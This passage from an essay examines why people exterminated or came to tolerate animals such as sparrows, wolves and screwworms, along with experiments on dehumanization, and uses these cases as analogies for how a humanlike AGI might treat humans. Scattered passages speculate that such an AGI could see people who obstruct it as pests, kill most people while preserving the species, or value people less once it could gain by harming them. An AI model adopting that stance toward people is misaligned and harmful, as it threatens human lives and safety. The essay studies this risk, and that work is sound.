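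Frank and colleagues compared 610 rural counties, some likely to have had many sparrows and others few. Nobody had counted the birds before the campaign, so the researchers used modern sightings to score each county on how well its climate, soil and elevation suited sparrows. They took harvest figures from local histories compiled in the 1990s, which were probably more reliable than the official statistics of the time. If killing sparrows damaged crops, harvests should have fallen most after 1958 in the counties best suited to sparrows.

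They put the comparison into an equation:

$$Y_{ct} = \sum_{\tau \neq 1957} \beta_\tau S_c \times 1\{t=\tau\} + \phi_c + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the harvest in county $c$ in year $t$, and $S_c$ is the county's sparrow score. The indicator $1\{t=\tau\}$ equals one in year $\tau$ and zero otherwise. The term $\phi_c$ removes lasting differences between counties, such as better soil, $\lambda_t$ removes anything that affected the whole country equally in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ covers whatever remains. Each $\beta_\tau$ measures how much more the harvest changed between 1957 and year $\tau$ in counties with a higher score.

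Before 1958, harvests in the counties better suited to sparrows were not falling behind those elsewhere. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation higher on the sparrow score lost an additional 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Rice and wheat harvests gradually recovered after the killing stopped. Harvests of sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, rose more in the better-suited counties, especially after 1960, when the government let farmers grow them for their own use.

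The government made the losses worse by assuming that killing sparrows would increase harvests and demanding more grain from the counties where harvests were falling fastest. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still claiming that the campaign had succeeded and that harvests were growing. That year, a county one standard deviation higher on the score had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, when the average death rate was 33.9 per 1,000.

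Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign reduced harvests nationwide by about 23 million tons of rice and 4 million tons of wheat, about a fifth of the crops lost in the famine. They attribute almost two million deaths to the campaign, about 6.5 percent of all deaths in those years. But they doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have killed so many people if the government had taken less grain.

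The crop estimates are more convincing than the death estimates. For 1958 to 1961 as a whole, counties with higher scores did not have clearly higher death rates when the researchers used the full range of scores. When they split the counties into a high group and a low group, the high group had about five more deaths per 1,000 people a year, a statistically significant difference. The evidence on deaths depends heavily on 1960 and on how the score is used. The national totals also assume that damage rose linearly with the score. When Frank and colleagues tried other assumptions, the totals changed, but the estimated losses of crops and lives were still substantial.

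Nobody recorded insect outbreaks county by county, so the study also can't directly show that insects ate the missing grain. The conditions that suit sparrows also suit rats, flies and mosquitoes, which the same campaign targeted, but killing those pests should have improved harvests or health, so it would not explain the losses. Other Great Leap Forward policies are a more serious rival explanation. Frank and colleagues allowed for several of them, including communal dining and the growth of steel production, and still found an effect on harvests. Their results make it likely that the campaign reduced harvests substantially, but the figure of two million deaths is much less certain.

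VoxDev, in an article on the study, says that the logic of the campaign "was not irrational on its face" and blames a failure to foresee its indirect effects. That is too kind to the government, because although the birds' usefulness was not as obvious as their taste for grain, Zhu had explained the danger before the killing began.

### Benefits to someone else

Wolves may also benefit people in ways that ranchers don't notice. Merz and colleagues cite recent research that found wolves reduce the cost of collisions between deer and vehicles by more than the value of the livestock they kill. Frank and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Raynor, Corbett Grainger and Dominic Parker on how wolves make roads safer through their effect on deer.

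If that result is right, exterminating wolves can leave a region worse off even when it makes ranchers richer. But drivers get the benefit of having wolves, and a driver who doesn't hit a deer can't know that a wolf prevented the accident. A rancher who learned about the research would still lose the same number of calves. His interests would change only if drivers paid him to put up with wolves or the government stopped him from killing them.

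Sparrows ate crop-eating insects in the same fields where they ate grain. The government that ordered the killing wanted that grain, so it had a selfish reason to stop once it understood that sparrows also protected the crop.

### Mistakes and self-interest

So some exterminators, but not all, acted against their own aims. Mao wanted larger harvests, but killing sparrows made them smaller. The Tasmanian farmers made a different mistake when they blamed thylacines for sheep that feral dogs had killed. The fishermen in British Columbia were right that basking sharks ruined their nets.

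The killing of American wolves was only partly a mistake. Wolves killed livestock, and ranchers probably gained from the wolves' disappearance, especially since the public paid for some of the hunting. But the government justified its spending by claiming that each wolf destroyed $1,000 worth of livestock a year, which was probably far too high. A better estimate might have persuaded Congress to spend less, though it would have done less to persuade ranchers who had found dead calves.

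Knowledge about an animal protects it only if the facts favor sparing it. Bailey knew a great deal about wolves, and he used that knowledge to write a manual for killing them. Mao spared sparrows because they turned out to be useful, so the end of the campaign against them doesn't show that anyone had come to care about them.

Knowledge also has to reach someone with the power and a reason to act on it. The farmers who lost their harvests could not end the campaign. Mao had the power to end it but ignored the biologists until insects had spread across the country. The mistake did not leave him hungry, which may be one reason he took so long to correct it.

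A well-informed AGI would be less likely to repeat the mistake Mao's government made with sparrows by removing people whose work it needed. But if people hindered it more than they helped it, understanding them better would not give it a selfish reason to spare them.

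## Protection, recovery and renewed killing

American ranchers never came to see wolves as useful in the way Mao's government came to see sparrows. Yet the United States stopped trying to exterminate wolves and later worked to bring them back. By then Americans were richer, knew more about predators and had had decades to reconsider, and any of these might explain the change. If tolerance follows reliably from wealth, knowledge or reflection, that would be reassuring about a humanlike AGI, which might have plenty of all three.

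### The mammalogists against the Biological Survey

Early in the twentieth century, even wildlife campaigners usually made an exception for predators. William Hornaday, who fought to end songbird hunting, wanted certain hawks shot on sight and called the wolf "the acme of cruelty". The Audubon Society, a bird protection group, killed predators on its own preserves. According to *Values for Varmints* (Dunlap, 1984), conservationists of the time were mostly trying to save a few useful or beautiful species.

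In 1924 a few zoologists, mainly from the West, challenged the Biological Survey at a meeting of the American Society of Mammalogists. They said its hunters were wiping out local populations and poisoning many animals by accident. They mostly argued that predators were useful, because predators ate rodents that competed with cattle for grass, their fur was worth money, and scientists wanted to study them. C. C. Adams cited the recent discovery of insulin in sharks as an example of the good that might come from "vermin".

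E. A. Goldman, who defended the Survey, replied that large predators "no longer have a place in our advancing civilization". He added that even if they disappeared from the United States, they would survive in Canada and Mexico.

The society set up a committee of three academics and two Survey biologists, including Vernon Bailey. It did not report until 1928, largely because it found so little evidence. A plague of mice in Kern County, California, shows why evidence was hard to get. The Survey had killed predators there in 1924 and 1925, and in January 1927 mice spread out from a dry lake bed in such numbers that people killed two tons of them at one warehouse. E. Raymond Hall, a zoologist from Berkeley, thought the lack of predators was the main cause. A Survey employee who arrived a week later blamed the long grass that had fed and hidden the mice. Neither man could compare the lake bed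 with a similar one where the predators were still alive.

The Survey's evidence was no better. Its trappers reported that the stomachs of dead coyotes were full of beef and mutton, but many of those coyotes had died from eating poisoned bait made of beef and mutton.

The best-informed opponents of the poisoning were prepared, at least in public, to accept the loss of the wolf. In 1930 the anatomist A. Brazier Howell sent the Survey a petition from 148 scientists, warning that its program endangered every carnivorous mammal. But he accepted that people sometimes had to control predators, and he declined to defend wolves and mountain lions, which he called "truly killers".

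The scientists' protest failed. By the mid-1920s, states, counties and livestock associations were providing a quarter of the Survey's budget, and the scientists had nothing comparable to offer. In 1931 Congress passed the Animal Damage Control Act, which approved a ten-year plan to kill predators and rodents. The protest did change the Survey's vocabulary. In 1928 its chief, Paul Redington, told his staff to stop using the word "extermination", although he had used it before Congress a year earlier. His earlier use of the word makes it harder to believe his 1931 statement that the policy had always been control.

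### What ecologists learned, and Leopold's change of mind

Research in the 1930s provided a better argument for protecting predators, though not the one the mammalogists had expected. Paul Errington began studying bobwhite quail in 1929 and found that the number of predators made little difference to how many quail survived the winter. Food and shelter mattered more. Between 1937 and 1941, Adolph Murie studied coyotes in Yellowstone and wolves in Alaska, and found that both killed mostly old, young or sick animals and did not endanger the herds.

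Errington's results weakened the claim that coyotes kept mice under control, because a predator that barely affects quail numbers may barely affect mouse numbers too. They also undermined the belief that killing predators would leave more game for hunters. They did not address the losses of ranchers, who lost money on each calf killed even if the herd survived.

Aldo Leopold, a forester who later taught at the University of Wisconsin, changed his mind about exterminating predators. Around 1920 he had led a campaign to rid New Mexico of its last predators. In 1929 he still did not object when his friend Herbert Stoddard wrote about exterminating hawks, although their letters show both men were having second thoughts. By the late 1930s he was publishing the essays that became *A Sand County Almanac*. In one of them he recalled shooting a wolf as a young man, when he believed that fewer wolves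 meant more deer, and described mountains that deer had since stripped bare. He had no herd to protect, so he could change his mind without losing income.

Dunlap thinks the scientists of the 1920s could not defend predators properly until ecologists had shown how species depend on one another. But he also quotes Olaus Murie, Adolph's brother, who worked for the Survey during the dispute. Murie wrote in 1952 that the scientists had not understood their own motives, and that "deep in their hearts" they cared about the coyote itself. This is one man's recollection after twenty years, but it fits the scientists' insistence that coyotes were useful when they lacked the evidence to prove it.

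If Murie was right, concern for the animals came first and ecology later helped to justify it. The research may have mattered more to people who didn't yet care about the animals. By 1935 the Audubon Society was citing Errington when it argued for protecting all species, including those with no economic value.

The National Park Service had ended predator control on its own land by the early 1930s. Dunlap calls this a policy of "outdoor zoos", in which wild animals could live undisturbed inside the parks but had to give way to human needs everywhere else.

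### Legal protection and the return of wolves

Federal protection for wolves began in 1967, under a forerunner of the Endangered Species Act. Fewer than 1,000 were left by then, according to Knappenberger's *Feds face lawsuit over reversal on wolf recovery plan*. In February 1972 President Richard Nixon banned the poisoning of predators by executive order. The following year Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required federal agencies that had been exterminating wolves and grizzly bears to start helping some of them recover (Michigan Public, 2024).

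Most ranchers had no wolves near them by then, so the new laws had little effect on them at first. That probably made the laws easier to pass.

In 1995 and 1996 the government caught wolves in Canada and released them in Yellowstone and Idaho, partly undoing the extermination. Goldman had cited Canada's wolves in 1924 as a reason not to worry about exterminating American ones.

Wolves have recovered best around the Great Lakes and in the northern Rockies. The figures below come from KBIA's *Trump plan would allow ranchers to kill wolves* (2026) for Minnesota and Michigan, PJ Media's *Trump Put Wolf Protections on the Clock* (2026) for Wisconsin, The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho officials say state's wolf population dropped by about 100 wolves* for Idaho, and Gorge News Center's *Washington's wolf population increases 17% in 2025* (2026) for Washington.

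| State | Latest figure for wolves | Policy in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Nearly 2,500 | Federal protection |
| Wisconsin | About 1,162 | Federal protection |
| Idaho | 1,129 in 2025 | State hunting and trapping, with a target of about 500 |
| Michigan | Over 750 | Federal protection |
| Washington | 270 at the end of 2025 | Federal protection in part of the state |

The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that is suing for a national recovery plan, puts the total at fewer than 8,000 wolves, living on less than 15 percent of their former range in the United States. That total is plausible, although the group has a reason to stress how incomplete the recovery is. The five states in the table together have about 5,800 wolves, and the table leaves out Montana, Wyoming and several states with smaller populations.

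### The people who lose livestock

Farmers who live near wolves often want the right to kill them. Jonathan Miller, who farms in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, told KBIA that a wolf once dragged a newborn calf across his yard, along with the hutch it was tied to. He lost more animals until he put up an electric fence, which has mostly kept his livestock safe. He still wants federal protection for wolves to end, and he said local people were already dealing with wolves themselves "in the back way".

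Dustin Soyring, a beef farmer in Wisconsin, was more accepting of wolves. The Department of Agriculture had put up a tall woven fence on his farm, which he called the most permanent solution he had found. He said wolves had a place in the ecosystem, but he wanted someone to make living with them more affordable. Regan Downey of the Wolf Conservation Center, an advocacy group, said that plants benefit when wolves eat deer and elk.

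Three interviews are too few to show how common these views are among farmers or city residents. Miller's case suggests that cutting a farmer's losses isn't always enough to make him tolerant. He may worry that the fence will fail, or he may dislike being told what he can do on his own land.

Livestock losses to wolves are small for the industry as a whole. Michigan had confirmed only three wolf attacks by October 2026, though Minnesota confirmed 102 killings of livestock and pets in 2025. In Washington, five of the 49 packs were involved in known attacks on livestock that year. Farmers say these counts miss many deaths. *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) reports that ranchers support ending federal protection for wolves even though wolves kill few cattle, and that cheaper foreign beef is hurting their incomes.

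### Hunting quotas and the order of September 2026

In 2011 Congress took wolves in Idaho and most of the northern Rockies off the endangered list, and Wyoming's wolves came off it in 2017. Idaho had an estimated 1,650 or more wolves in 2020 and 1,129 in 2025. The state changed its counting method between those years, so the size of the decline is uncertain. It now estimates the population partly from genetic information in a tooth taken from each dead wolf. State officials say the decline was intentional, and they want to reduce the population further, to about 500.

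Wyoming lets people hunt wolves all year without a license in most of the state. In 2025 wolves there killed or injured 59 farm animals, and agencies and members of the public killed 49 wolves in response, according to the Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Wyoming Gray Wolf Monitoring and Management 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Hunters killed another 31 under a quota of 44, as Western Livestock Journal's *Wyoming wolf population remains above recovery goals* reports.

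Idaho's target of 500 alone doesn't show whether the state wants some wolves to survive or would kill more if it didn't risk federal intervention. If the population falls too far, the federal government could protect wolves again and take control away from the state. Public Domain's *Denial Of Gray Wolf Protections Violated Endangered Species Act, Judge Rules* describes a ruling by Judge Donald Molloy, who ordered federal officials to reconsider protection for western wolves because of the increased killing in Idaho and Montana.

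In November 2025 the Trump administration said protecting gray wolves was "no longer appropriate" and gave up on preparing a national recovery plan, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Lawsuit seeks mandate for federal government to protect gray wolves* (2026). On September 4, 2026, Trump ordered the Interior Department to decide whether gray wolves and the rarer Mexican wolves still met the criteria for their current protection, and to begin reducing or removing it. He also told officials to make it easier to kill wolves where necessary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

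At the signing, Trump told ranchers that they had not been allowed to protect themselves or their cattle (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department has until December 3 to decide, and had not announced a decision as of November 20, according to *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list* (George-Griffin, 2026). The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to end federal protection. The European Union weakened its protection of wolves in 2025, which gave member states more freedom to allow hunting.

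Federal judges have reversed earlier American attempts to end protection for wolves. The Obama administration ended it around the Great Lakes in 2011, and a court restored it in 2014. The first Trump administration ended it across the rest of the country in a rule that took effect in 2021 and was overturned by a court in 2022. Before that ruling, Wisconsin held a hunt in which people exceeded the state's quota within days. The state has since tightened its rules, but the hunt suggests that federal law had been preventing people from killing wolves who were ready to do so as soon as they could.

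### Killing that continues under protection

The federal program for killing troublesome animals, now called Wildlife Services, never ended. It killed 375,616 native animals in the 2025 fiscal year, about as many as in each of the previous three years, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *"Cyanide Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026). The group opposes the program but takes its figures from government data. The total can't be treated as a count of predators killed for ranchers, because APHIS, the agency that runs the program, also deals with birds that eat crops or collide with aircraft.

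Deaths from the program's cyanide devices fell from 4,664 in 2024 to 202 in 2025. That made little difference to the total, because cyanide had caused only about 1 percent of the deaths.

Some of the killing is preventive, or at least does not follow any recorded loss. An analysis of three years of the program's Montana records, broadcast by Alabama Public Radio (2024), found that about 11,000 animals, most of them coyotes, were killed in places with no recorded damage to livestock. Figueroa (2026), in *Federal agency accidentally killed 2 protected Oregon wolves last year*, reports that agents who were supposed to be removing coyotes in southern Oregon in 2025 killed two protected wolves by mistake.

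Protected animals can also be killed legally. Wildlife Services killed at least 1,500 gray wolves over nine years in states where they had federal protection, according to NPR's *data sentences*, the notes for an NPR investigation. Lundquist (2026) reports in *GYE grizzly deaths prompt more concern about ESA changes* that agencies killed 25 grizzly bears around Yellowstone in 2026 after attacks on cattle. In the same article, a Wyoming official said the population was not in trouble because about 300 cubs were born each year.

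That answer shows how limited the change in policy has been. Officials now try to keep the species alive, but they still accept killing individual animals that get in people's way. Wyoming's official was thinking about the population, in which one bear can replace another.

### Pests that informed people still want to eradicate

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, mainly livestock and wildlife but sometimes people. Its larvae burrow into the flesh and eat it, and the infections can kill. Government programs removed the fly from North and Central America, but it recently returned to Central America. The White House said in September 2026 that only two active cases remained in the United States.

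The usual method stops screwworms from reproducing, without killing adult flies. Workers breed huge numbers of the flies, sterilize them with radiation and drop them from planes, so that wild females mate with sterile males and have no young. This would probably cost too much across South America, where the fly is still common, so scientists have developed a strain whose female larvae die unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders can use it to release only males, which are cheaper to raise. Males also need less radiation, so they stay healthier and mate more often.

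Releasing these males without sterilizing them would pass the trait on and kill their female descendants for a few generations. Scientists might also add a gene drive, which makes an animal pass a trait to nearly all of its offspring, so the trait keeps spreading. Combining these methods might make the species extinct.

In May 2024 ethicists, biologists and social scientists met to discuss whether it would be right to drive the screwworm fly to extinction. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presents their conclusions. The case for extinction is that screwworms cause severe suffering, threaten food supplies and sometimes kill people slowly and painfully. The fly's return to Central America also suggests that clearing one region at a time may never be enough.

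The arguments against making the screwworm extinct are that a species may have value in itself, and that screwworms might feed other animals or keep deer numbers down. The group found these arguments less convincing, because removing the fly from North and Central America had caused no known serious ecological harm. Most members supported extinction.

They reached a different conclusion about the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year. The case for eradicating these mosquitoes is arguably stronger than the case for eradicating screwworms, but wiping out the mosquitoes would be unnecessary because people could end malaria by eliminating the parasite that causes it. Bed nets, vaccines and better health care could all help, as could a gene drive that stopped the mosquitoes from carrying the parasite.

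House mice and two species of rats threaten rare birds on many islands. The group accepted that a gene drive might be a more humane way to remove the rodents than traps or poison. But it rejected using one if there was more than a negligible risk that the drive would spread beyond the island and make the whole species extinct.

These judgments show that reflection can limit extermination without ruling it out. The Hastings Center's later essay *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* says that economic interest alone would not justify extinction. By that standard, neither the ranchers' case against wolves nor the fishermen's case against basking sharks would have justified wiping them out. If a humanlike AGI reasoned as the group did about mosquitoes, it would also look for a nonlethal way to stop people from obstructing it.

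Kaebnick and colleagues admit that their willingness to eradicate screwworms may partly reflect a dislike of parasites, or an old belief that some species rank higher than others. They note that conservationists remove lice and mites from endangered animals even when those parasites can live nowhere else. People seem to find extermination easier to justify the less an animal resembles them, and an AGI might not see much resemblance between itself and people.

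### Why some people became tolerant

Wolves got legal protection partly because there were few left to bother anyone, and opposition grew as they spread back into ranching country. Wealth probably helped too, because a rich country can pay for fences and compensate farmers for dead calves. These reasons help explain why people tolerated wolves, but not why anyone wanted them back in Yellowstone after they had gone, when the cheapest policy was to do nothing.

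Dunlap connects the change with the growth of cities, where people came to see nature as "a weekend vacation" instead of a threat. Distance from the harm removes a reason to kill predators, which helps explain why a wolf advocate and a Colorado rancher disagree, but it doesn't give people a reason to protect the animals. Yellowstone's managers had no livestock to protect when they killed the park's wolves. Most of the congressmen who voted in 1931 were probably not sheep farmers either, and Dunlap says that most of them had no interest in saving "useless" animals.

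Ecological knowledge gave the Audubon Society grounds to defend every species, not only the useful ones, but it also helps Idaho deliberately reduce its wolf population. Moral concern is harder to measure than the other explanations, but it seems necessary to explain why people with no stake in wolves spent years in court trying to protect them. That concern took effect through laws that could restrain people who did not share it. An AGI that was rich, well informed and safe from harm would have fewer reasons to kill people, but without some concern for them it might still have no reason to tolerate even a small nuisance.

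Concern for a species may also do little to protect its individual members. Idaho's plan would reduce the state's wolf population by about 70 percent from the 2020 estimate, but the species would survive. An AGI with a similar policy toward people could preserve humanity while killing most people.

Even real concern does little good if it comes too late. Tasmania protected the thylacine only when it was almost extinct. The National Park Service ended predator control only a few years after rangers killed the last wolves on record in Yellowstone's campaign, but the park then had no wolf population for more than sixty years. It has one again because wolves had survived in Canada, but no other country had thylacines to replace Tasmania's.

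## Experiments on when people will harm animals and other people

Historians can seldom tell whether a particular rancher or settler killed out of indifference or hatred, because he may have given the same reasons either way. Psychologists can give people a motive for harming someone, then change one fact about the victim and see whether people's answers change.

### A broken thumb for two million dollars

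A common explanation of atrocities is that people are normally reluctant to hurt others, and that dehumanization removes this restraint. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this explains instrumental violence but not moral violence. In instrumental violence, the attacker harms the victim to get something else and does not want him to suffer. In moral violence, the attacker thinks the victim deserves to suffer, which makes little sense unless the victim has a mind. Instrumental violence is close to indifferent harm, and moral violence is close to hostile harm, although hostile harm also includes plain spite.

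Rai and colleagues used a narrow measure of dehumanization in their five experiments. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how capable the victims were of things like making plans, feeling pain, loving and hating, with lower ratings meaning that they saw less of a mind in the victims. The researchers avoided asking whether victims were like vermin, because someone who says yes may just dislike them. All the participants were Americans who earned 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

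The first two experiments were surveys. Among 187 people, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments. The correlation between perceived mind and approval was −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. For executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers, it was −0.01. The second survey asked 101 people about drone strikes. Those who saw less mind in the victims approved more when the question mentioned Iraqi civilians (−0.34), but not when it mentioned Islamic State terrorists (0.11, too close to zero to count as a relationship). Neither survey establishes cause, since people who already approve of drone strikes may prefer not to think about the victims' minds.

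The other three experiments changed one thing at a time:

| What the researchers changed | People | When the motive was money | When the motive was punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| They called the victim "a man" instead of describing his personality | 363 | Willingness to harm him rose from 3.90 to 4.64 out of 7 | No clear change (4.13 to 4.04) |
| They asked people to imagine harming the victim | 352 | Ratings of his mind fell from 4.46 to 3.91 out of 5 | No clear change (3.78 to 3.98) |
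| They did the same with a sleeping victim | 362 | No clear change (2.85 to 2.99) | Ratings of his mind rose from 2.98 to 3.60 |

In the first experiment, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million, while others read that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of the participants were told only that he was a man, and the rest read that he was John, 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure.

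The description of John reduced people's willingness to hurt him for money by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It made no difference to people who wanted to punish him. But the evidence for a difference between these two results is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the description mattered equally in both cases, a contrast this large would turn up by chance about 9 percent of the time. People may also treat anyone they know something about less harshly, whether or not they have thought about that person's mind.

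Even John was not very safe. With $2 million on offer, the average answer was just below the middle of the scale.

The last two experiments tested whether wanting to harm someone changes how much of a mind people see in him. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil and enjoyed making others suffer. Imagining doing it for money lowered their ratings of his mind by about 0.7 standard deviations, twice the effect in the thumb experiment. Imagining doing it as punishment raised their ratings if he was asleep, perhaps because there is little point in punishing someone who can't feel it.

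The effect of the $10 is the more worrying result if an AGI is humanlike. Even if designers made the AGI good at recognizing human minds, it might see people as having less of a mind once it could gain by harming them.

### Whether the result holds up

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to reproduce one result from each of 26 online experiments, usually with many more participants, and succeeded with 14. Researchers who bet on the outcomes had ranked the Rai study among the twelve least likely to replicate. Only four of those twelve replicated, and FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists the Rai study as one that did.

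The replication used 855 people, compared with 182 in the original. Since 182 is about half of the 363 people in the thumb experiment, the team probably repeated only the half about money. If so, dehumanization probably makes people more willing to harm others for gain, but the team didn't test whether it leaves punishment unaffected. The true effect may also be smaller than a third of a standard deviation, because effects in even the successful replications averaged only about 70 percent of their original size.

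Other research suggests that people do dehumanize those they want to punish. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that the angrier and more disgusted people were with an offender, the more they dehumanized him, with correlations mostly around 0.3. In *'It's not just immoral!'*, a study of how people judge wrongdoers, participants rated people as "less evolved" the more their behavior harmed others.

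Rai and colleagues would say that measures like these confuse dehumanization with condemnation, because calling a murderer less evolved may be a way of condemning him. Fincher and colleagues objected that Rai and colleagues' definition left out broader kinds of dehumanization. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defended its narrowness as a strength. The narrow definition does make the results easier to interpret, but it also means that the experiments can't show whether calling people vermin makes others more willing to punish them.

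### Harming one animal to save five

Most people say it would be wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a train from killing five others. The rule behind this answer, which philosophers call a deontological constraint, forbids harming an innocent person even when the harm would do more good overall. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing it, the idea that such rules protect only humans, and that people should decide how to treat animals only by weighing harms against benefits.

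In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) tested whether most people think this way. Their ten studies, with 4,662 participants, used dilemmas in which harming a few humans or animals would save a larger number. Participants found it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save many animals than to harm a few humans to save many humans. The constraint against harming a few to save many was strongest for humans and grew weaker, in order, for dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and objects. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola conclude that people also apply moral constraints to animals, but much weaker ones.

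Participants thought that animals suffered less than humans and had simpler minds, which explained part of the gap. But the gap remained when Caviola and colleagues described animals that could suffer more and think better than some humans, and even when participants felt closer to the animals. Caviola's team attributes the rest to speciesism, the tendency to value animals less because of their species alone. Some participants may not have believed in such intelligent animals, in which case perceived mental capacity explains more of the gap than it seems to.

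If a humanlike AGI favored its own kind in the same way, it could protect people less than it would another AGI, even after they convinced it that they think and suffer.

Careful thought doesn't necessarily help animals. In experiments with 3,288 people, Caviola and Capraro (2020) asked some participants to think emotionally and others to deliberate. Those who deliberated prioritized humans over animals more than the emotional group did, and favored dogs over other animals less. Their deliberation may not be comparable to that of the ethicists who discussed driving the screwworm extinct, who had far longer to reflect and had arguments to answer.

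Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which children aged four to ten thought hurting a dog was as wrong as hurting a child, though they thought giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. If children favor humans less than adults do, people may learn part of this preference as they grow up, and an AGI with human instincts but a different upbringing might not learn it.

These dilemmas still differ from pest control because the animals in them had done nothing wrong and the benefit mostly went to other animals, whereas a farmer who poisons mice benefits himself and may have a grievance against them. An experiment closer to the farmer's situation, *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind reduces instrumental violence against animals*, tested whether people who thought more about an animal's feelings would be less willing to harm it for gain.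 They were somewhat less willing, but some of the overall effects were not clearly different from zero.

### How the pigeon became a pest

These experiments gave participants a description of the animals, but outside the laboratory people decide for themselves which animals are pests. *How Pigeons Became Rats* (Jerolmack, 2008) traced how people came to see pigeons as pests, using New York Times articles from 1851 to 2006 and later coverage in other newspapers. In the late nineteenth century, the Times sympathized with pigeons and condemned the sport of shooting them. By the 1930s and 1940s, according to Audubon, the bird society's magazine, pigeons had become a nuisance that nested on landmarks and dirtied statues and sidewalks. Within a few decades, people saw them as a public enemy and called them "rats with wings".

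Jerolmack attributes the change to people's ideas about where nature belongs. A pigeon on a statue is a wild creature in a place set aside for people. A writer who published a book about pests gave Audubon a simpler explanation, that people disdain pigeons because they no longer have a use for them. Both explanations could be right, since people might tolerate the droppings of a bird they valued.

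Newspapers are better evidence of what journalists thought than of how many pigeons people killed, and there may have been more pigeons to complain about. Still, pigeons had lived in cities for thousands of years before this happened. An animal can apparently become a pest without behaving any worse, if people change what they want from the place where it lives. The same could happen to people if an AGI found a new use for the land they occupied.

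The history doesn't show whether the label "pest" itself makes people more willing to harm. In a related experiment, Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues (2008) exposed participants to words associated with apes. Those participants were then more willing to excuse police violence against a suspect, but only if the suspect was African American. This suggests that an animal comparison can affect how people judge violence, but it doesn't show that participants thought the suspect was less than human.

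### Whether killers see their victims as animals

The psychologist Harriet Over made that objection to the experiment in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), a wider attack on dehumanization research. She notes that a rat can learn to associate a gray square with food without mistaking the square for food. She also argues that writers on atrocities have collected the animal insults and ignored everything else that propagandists wrote. In 1939 the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews parasites and worms, but in the same work he called them swindlers, thieves and deceivers, which are accusations that make sense only against people.

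People also compare themselves to animals when they want to sound brave. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves, whereas Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes to make others hate them. Calling people pandas would be odd but not very offensive, even though pandas are no more human than rats. Over thinks comparisons like the Rwandan one work by spreading disgust and fear, and that calling a group "the enemy" can do much the same.

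Her most important point is that killers have often humiliated their victims or killed some of them publicly to warn the rest, whereas people don't kill rats publicly to warn other rats. The philosopher Kate Manne made a related argument in 2016, summarized in The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021), that recognizing people as human does less to make others treat them decently than many theorists assume. Killers may see their victims as human and guilty, as the settlers who avenged spearings in Tasmania probably did.

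This fits Rai and colleagues' claim about moral violence. But describing John's personality barely changed people's willingness to punish him, so Over goes too far when she cites Rai and colleagues as showing that thinking about a target's mind increases moral violence.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) defended the research in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replying that Over had attacked a "straw man". They wrote that dehumanization is a matter of degree, so a person can see others as somewhat less human without believing they are rats. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, thought her suggestions for future research were useful but her objections were exaggerated. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over still doubted that dehumanization correctly describes how people come to denigrate and harm others.

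The reply about degree answers some of Over's points about language, since a propagandist can portray his victims as cunning but lacking compassion. It doesn't explain why some creatures with few human qualities are safe. Over mentions babies, who have no refinement or complex beliefs, and pets, which are not human. People look after both, so seeing a creature as less than human isn't enough to make people harm it.

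But nobody stands to gain much by harming a baby or a pet. The thumb experiment suggests that seeing less of a mind in a creature matters when a person already has a reason to harm it. People who give money to protect pandas might feel differently if pandas ate their crops, as farmers near wolves often do about wolves. Over's examples therefore offer little reassurance about how creatures that are in the way will be treated.

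It is harder to say how much dehumanization contributed to real massacres. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, notes that histories of genocide often link dehumanization to mass violence, but that there is little empirical evidence for the link.

### What the experiments leave out

None of the victims of instrumental harm in the Rai experiments was harmed for being in the way. Sweatshop workers and laboratory animals are useful to the people who harm them, and the Iraqi civilians died as a side effect. Whoever broke the stranger's thumb would get $2 million, so the stranger is more like a wolf killed for a bounty than one killed to protect sheep. People would probably also find it easier to harm someone in their way if they saw less of a mind in that person, but this is an inference from the other cases.

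The stakes were also mostly imaginary. In a study that Caviola and colleagues describe, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put participants in front of two cages of mice wired to a shock machine. They told participants that five mice in one cage would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other. Of the people who faced the cages, 84 percent pressed the button. When the researchers only described the situation, 66 percent said they would press it. So what people say they would do to an animal can differ from what they do. If the victims were people, or the motives selfish, participants could turn out to be less willing to act than they say.

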